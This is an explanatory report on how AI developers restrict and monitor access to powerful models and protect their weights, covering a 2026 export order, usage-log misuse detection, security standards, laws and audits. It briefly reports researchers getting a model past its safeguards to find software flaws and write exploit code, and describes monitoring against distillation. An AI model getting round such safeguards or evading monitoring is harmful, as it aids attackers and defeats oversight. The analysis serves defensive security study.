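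On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

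Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order might look like this as an access rule.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"query", resource in Models::"mythos-class")
when { principal.nationality == "US" };
```

If no customer's record contains a nationality, this rule permits nobody.

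A developer can't easily infer a user's citizenship from the data it already has. A payment card or network address may suggest where someone lives, but a Canadian and an American who both live in Chicago can look identical. Former White House official Dean Ball pointed out that the order could bar non-Americans living in the United States, according to The Indian Express's *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. The article suggested that users might have to prove their citizenship. If 100 million people did so and each check took a minute of staff time, the work would take more than 800 person-years. Automated checks would be much faster, but a company couldn't introduce them in one evening.

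Business customers are even harder to check. A bank might send questions from 5,000 employees through one internal tool with a single API key. The developer sees one customer and has to rely on the bank to know who is typing. National Law Review warns that the bank could have export obligations of its own if its software passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even automatically.

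The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is a strong objection if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself, and it says the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

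Nationality was a poor attribute for managing this risk because the technique would have worked equally well for an American. The choice probably came from export controls, which regulate what foreigners can obtain.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

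Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### What usage logs reveal

The laboratory checks Ines's identity when she applies, but someone else may be using her account six months later. To find out, the laboratory needs an audit log of customers' requests. The log should also record the network address, the exemption used, the length of the answer and any classifier alarm.

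| Misuse | Possible sign in the log | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several people share one account | Requests from Lisbon and Warsaw within minutes, or activity 22 hours a day | A VPN, or an agent working overnight |
| A customer resells access | Questions about dozens of unrelated companies' software | A consultancy with many clients |
| A rival copies answers in bulk | Similarly worded questions on every subject, with few follow-ups | A researcher testing the model |

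A customer's stated purpose helps the laboratory tell misuse from innocent activity. Ines told the laboratory that four people would test hospitals' software. If her account is then used to examine software for a shipping company and an online casino, the laboratory has good reason to ask her why.

Bulk copying is harder to spot because a rival can spread it across many accounts. A rival that wanted 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would pay $500,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, plus a smaller charge for the questions. That is less than a hundredth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, although a copy trained on those answers may be much worse than the original.

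A rival that asked 10 million questions from a single account would be obvious. If it spread them across 5,000 accounts, each could ask 20 questions a day and the rival would finish in 100 days. No account would look unusual, and together they would produce only 1 per cent of the laboratory's 10 billion daily tokens.

The laboratory has a better chance if it groups accounts by what they have in common, such as payment cards, sign-up dates or the wording of their questions. If the 5,000 accounts share 40 cards, each card pays for 125 accounts on average. A careful rival would use more cards, but each extra card and identity would add to its costs.

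Grouping works only on records the laboratory still has. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. In this example, 30 days of records would contain about 3 million of the copied answers.

Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models, a practice called distillation. When its classifiers flag possible distillation, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable, so a rival can copy only the weaker model. Switching models also does less harm to an innocent customer than closing the account, which matters because most alarms about rare misuse are false.

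### Who gets left out

Anthropic's early data showed that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but someone who analyses malware for a living may trigger them all day. If she works alone, she can apply only for the lower tier at either company. An applicant in a country whose government could demand access may also be refused, however good her own record is.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to widen access. OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals in February 2026. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security and let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It also said that some projects in its rare disease grant programme could qualify for exemptions from its biology classifiers.

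These measures help software maintainers more than outsiders who look for flaws in other people's products. An outside researcher working alone still has almost no way to get access to the upper tiers.

Whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If several freely available models can find a flaw, withholding that ability from an honest researcher protects nobody. Anthropic's reply to the Amazon report supports this argument for simple flaws. The case for restricting access is much stronger for difficult attacks that only the restricted model can carry out.

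### What approved customers give up

Ines's requests would describe unrepaired flaws in hospital systems. A month of such requests from hundreds of security companies would be very useful to an attacker, so storing them for monitoring creates a new target. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would go further by storing the data in the customer's own infrastructure and checking it there automatically. This would address the privacy objection better than a promise to handle the data carefully, because the developer would no longer hold everyone's requests in one place. The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, the company let some customers keep their existing agreements against data retention.

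### Gatekeepers that also sell security tools

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they may have to judge applications from competitors.

In October 2026, Anthropic wasn't yet accepting applications from customers who wanted to build products on exempted access, though its own product, Claude Security, could already run on Mythos 5. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for the delay, because a customer's product could give the model's abilities to people Anthropic had never checked. It was also working with selected partners to add Mythos 5 to their products, but other companies could lose business while they waited.

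The developer has advantages in making these decisions because it can see how customers use the model and can withdraw an exemption without waiting for a court or a ministry. The June order is a reason not to leave every decision to the government. Anthropic objected to that order, saying that decisions to block a model should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Refused customers could reasonably ask for the same. Anthropic publishes general reasons why an organisation might not get access, but its programme page describes no appeal process. The hypothetical laboratory could give each refused applicant a specific reason, unless doing so would help an attacker, and let a reviewer with no stake in its security products reconsider the case. It could also publish how many applications it refuses by country and organisation size.

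## How strict are AI companies in practice, and who checks?

A developer can make customers prove who they are and describe their security before it gives them a restricted model. Outsiders know much less about the developer's own security, and until recently they had no detailed checklist to compare it with. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes one, with 262 controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders. It addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

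RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the source of several rules described earlier, including dual authorisation and the minimum contents of an audit record. Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, so they don't have to learn a new system for AI.

The catalogue's controls often contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires the organisation to review its accounts but lets it choose how often. A laboratory could write "every three months" or "every five years", and an auditor who checked only whether the laboratory followed its own rule would pass it either way. A standard for model weights is therefore useful only if it fills in the important blanks or limits the choices.

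RAND expects a developer to introduce the controls step by step over six to 12 months. That means completing at least one every working day, which is plausible only for a company that already has many of them or can put several teams to work at once. The number of controls in place is also a poor measure of safety, because a laboratory with 261 of them can still have its model stolen if it leaves an old checkpoint store open to its whole network.

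### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI through documents called overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one type of system, fills in some of their blanks and adds advice. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, four for organisations that use AI and one for companies that develop it. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

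The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the quarter that ended in June and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. That outline was still the newest text on the project's page when NIST renamed the project in October.

The outline covers the use of predictive AI to forecast machine failures and screen job applicants. Some of its advice would also suit an AI laboratory. It recommends giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

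Its advice on exfiltration fits a laboratory less well. It assumes that data theft may do less harm during development and training than after release. That may be true of a model that sorts job applications, but not of the invented laboratory's 20 checkpoints. A company that met only the "moderate" baseline, which NIST assumes an organisation already has, would also lack the control that prevents exfiltration.

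The overlay for AI developers would matter most here. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from the catalogue to two existing sets of advice, one on secure software development and one on managing misuse, and adds the note "resources pending".

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Pentagon will probably consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes a new security requirement for AI.

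### What developers promise in public

The main developers publish policies that say how they will protect dangerous models. The table summarises what the 2025 versions promised about security.

| Developer | Promise in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against non-state thieves for models above certain capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels, matched to RAND's scale, that rise with a model's abilities |
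| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with "High" capability, including limits on access |
| Meta | Access for only a small group of experts if a model crosses its most serious risk threshold |
| xAI | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information |

These policies describe attackers and security principles more than they describe who can access what. None gives the number of employees who can copy the weights, so a reader can't tell whether a developer is near RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people or far above it.

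Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was unusually specific about when a higher standard applied. Its ASL-2 standard was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model had to meet the ASL-3 security standard if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. The policy left security against state attackers to ASL-4.

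Anthropic judged for itself whether it met the standard. The policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, let staff report violations to that officer anonymously, and committed Anthropic to seeking advice from outside experts. These safeguards are useful, but an advisory role doesn't give outside experts an auditor's right to inspect the permission system.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version built around risk reports and public roadmaps of safety goals. Transformer reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic can still hold itself to ASL-3 security, but it no longer promises to pause if it fails to meet that standard.

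### Does a cloud partner's technician count as an insider?

Before the rewrite, an outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its ASL-3 promise. The standard was meant to stop corporate spies, but Anthropic's models ran in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it in AI.

The critic argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to steal the weights, and that the team could get long, unsupervised access to a machine by altering the entry records or sending a copy of the model to a different server. With unlimited physical access, the critic argued, a skilled team could probably read the decrypted weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference describes protections against such attacks, but the critic believed most of these protections weren't yet standard in data centres.

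But the standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who can get access to systems that process the weights. If that group includes the cloud companies' staff, the attack was outside the standard and Anthropic hadn't broken its promise. The critic, however, thought "insider" naturally meant someone who works for Anthropic.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. A colleague of his first said the scenario was out of scope, then later explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, a cloud technician who has physical access to the machine but no permission to open the weights is one of the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. The colleague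 believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details.

In his clarification, he conceded most of the critic's argument about wording, but that didn't establish that Anthropic had broken its promise. Whether it had depends on whether the technician could actually get the weights out. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no administrator can log in and read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that defences against remote administrators often fail against someone with unlimited access to the hardware. The *TEE.fail* attack supports that general worry, but it targeted protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, so it isn't direct evidence about Amazon's servers.

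The attack also seems unlikely. The critic estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. He didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless, but he objected that a promise loses its value if nobody outside the company can tell what it covers.

At the invented laboratory, the number of insiders the policy excludes depends on how it defines them. A policy that excludes insiders with permission to open the weights leaves out the 15 inference engineers and whoever approves their requests. One that excludes everyone with access to machines that process the weights also leaves out 300 employees of the cloud partner. The laboratory could prevent the dispute by publishing both numbers and saying which group its defences are meant to stop.

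### Wide access at OpenAI

The fullest public account of everyday access inside an AI developer is a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board.

Their main complaint was that access was too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone who could read the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and in Slack, a messaging program. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves in the past, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

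Three people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools for their own work, and the company didn't always check the changes for security problems.

OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the main repository doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August the executive in charge of an internal security initiative moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

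The sources were anonymous and some of their complaints are years old, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's past permissions than of its current ones. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

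Anthropic has had a similar problem. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither break-in is reported to have reached any weights, which fits the view that these companies guard weights more closely than related knowledge.

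### The charges against an OpenAI engineer

On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested a Saudi national, then an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. The filing also describes frequent contact between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI start-up. No court has ruled on these allegations.

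*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access. Those limits would address only half of the allegations, because file permissions can't stop a microphone from recording a conversation. To prevent that, a company needs to control who enters the room and search it for devices.

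Tighter permissions could have limited what the AI tool showed the engineer. If it showed him documents he couldn't have opened himself, it was a confused deputy, like the assistant that told Lena what Mara earns. If he could already open all of them, the tool worked as designed, and the weakness was that an engineer had access to executives' travel plans. Either way, the tool would have made the search much easier.

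### Why ideas are harder to fence in than weights

A laboratory can keep its weights in a few guarded stores and have programs do most of the reading, but its research ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. RAND therefore treats compartmentalisation, which means dividing people and information into groups so that each person knows only what they need, as the main defence for ideas.

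Suppose the invented laboratory has 200 researchers who can all read about every project. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person who knows a given secret will be compromised that year. If the laboratory divides them into ten groups of 20 and keeps each secret within one group, the chance falls to under 10 per cent.

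The same division cuts the pairs of researchers who can discuss their work freely from 19,900 to 1,900. Most of the separated pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but the laboratory can't know in advance which ones would have. Two groups may also spend months on the same problem without realizing it.

Strict access controls can slow AI companies down, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The controls also conflict with the companies' culture. Many of their researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work openly, and the companies use a similar culture to attract staff.

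The effects of slower work and stolen ideas can both be roughly estimated in computing power. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, a laboratory that worked 10 per cent more slowly for a year would end up about five weeks behind and need about 11 per cent more computing power to reach the performance it would otherwise have had. A rival that stole a year of the laboratory's ideas could reach the same performance as before with roughly a third of the computing power.

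The theft looks much worse than the delay, but only the delay is certain. The delay also harms only the company, whereas a theft could harm the rest of the world too if the stolen ideas help someone build a dangerous model. Each company therefore has a reason to choose less security than would be best for everyone, even if its managers estimate the risks correctly.

The burden on a company depends heavily on the level of protection. RAND considers the first two of its five levels for protecting ideas to be ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider threat programme and network segmentation, and probably still suits a normal company. At the top two levels, staff might work in shielded, isolated rooms, pass vetting to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication. RAND expects protecting ideas at these levels to conflict with productivity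 more than protecting weights does, and suggests that some measures might need government help.

A laboratory can protect its model weights and its ideas at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 because it thinks attackers want the weights more. However, stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

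Finished models are easier to secure than research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that only run trained models and are designed to meet SL5. Data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction, would connect their parts. RAND says that developers could build these centres today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. But the software is fixed and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them for purposes such as national security and emergency response, not general use. They would suit researchers badly because researchers change their software every day. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues call for standards that take productivity into account.

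### What the law requires

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary. The European Union has the broadest binding duty. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives that word some content. It asks companies that sign it to do the following, among other things:

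- Keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights.
- Give access only to the people and software that need it, require multi-factor authentication, and check the permissions at least every six months.
- Monitor access, and raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
- Carry out background checks on people who could get access to the weights.

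The register would help with forgotten checkpoints, and the six-monthly check is an access review. In the invented laboratory, four inference engineers change jobs each year. With a check every six months, about two people would have outdated access just before each review, compared with eight after two years without one.

Signing is optional, and signatories may use different measures that achieve the same aims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

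Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. But the law doesn't limit how many people may have access. A company could let 20 people or 2,000 copy its weights and still comply, provided it describes its security truthfully and does what it promised.

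SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The category that covers theft of the weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might have no duty to report under that category if a thief copied a model and used it quietly. The law doesn't require an independent security audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Some laws also restrict the security controls a company can use. Illinois, for example, requires employers to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, including for biometric locks on server rooms.

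The table separates binding duties from voluntary ones.

| Rule | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding duty to publish a framework and follow it | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | State authorities |
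| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | An external auditor for each company |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Voluntary proposal | Nobody, unless a company arranges it |
| NIST's AI overlays | Voluntary and unfinished | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

The AI Office has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though the company might lose customers if it were officially found to have broken its own security promises.

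Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor may check only that a control exists on the day of the visit, or test whether it worked over a longer period, usually by sampling records. The invented laboratory approves about 1,500 requests to load the weights each year. Suppose 30 of them should have been refused. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one of those 30, and the chance that it includes the one request a thief used.

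| Requests examined | Finds at least one of 30 bad approvals | Finds one particular theft |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 87% | 6.7% |
| All 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

These are the chances of picking the right record, and the auditor still has to recognise that something is wrong with it. A sample can show that approvals have become careless, but it will probably miss a single theft. Software can compare every approval with every load and give the auditor a short list of mismatches to examine by hand.

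The auditor can check access controls without opening the weights. She can count the members of the "weight-readers" group, read the access rules, compare the storage server's log with network traffic records, and ask the laboratory to demonstrate that an expired approval no longer works. She should also ask the laboratory to show how it found all its copies of the model. If she needs an account on the system to do this, the laboratory should limit and log her access like anyone else's.

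Outsiders usually learn little from an audit. A full report would help attackers find weaknesses, so companies tend to publish only a certificate or a short summary. The company also normally chooses and pays the auditor, and can define the audit narrowly enough to leave out its weakest systems. For example, a certificate for the customer-facing service may not cover the research cluster where model checkpoints are stored.

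Other industries have stronger checks. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI. American nuclear regulators oversee mock attacks on power plants to test the guards. In a similar test at an AI laboratory, an independent team would be given an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the weights.

A US executive order in June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The process is meant to assess what a model can do in cybersecurity, not who at the company can copy it. Semafor's *View* reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details.

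In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such reviews are reasonable but objects to secret criteria. She points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits of frontier systems.

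The same division would work for access to weights. A regulator could publish the maximum number of people who may copy a model and how often a company must review their permissions, while keeping its test methods and each company's results secret. Knowing that the limit was 20 people, for example, would help an attacker very little.
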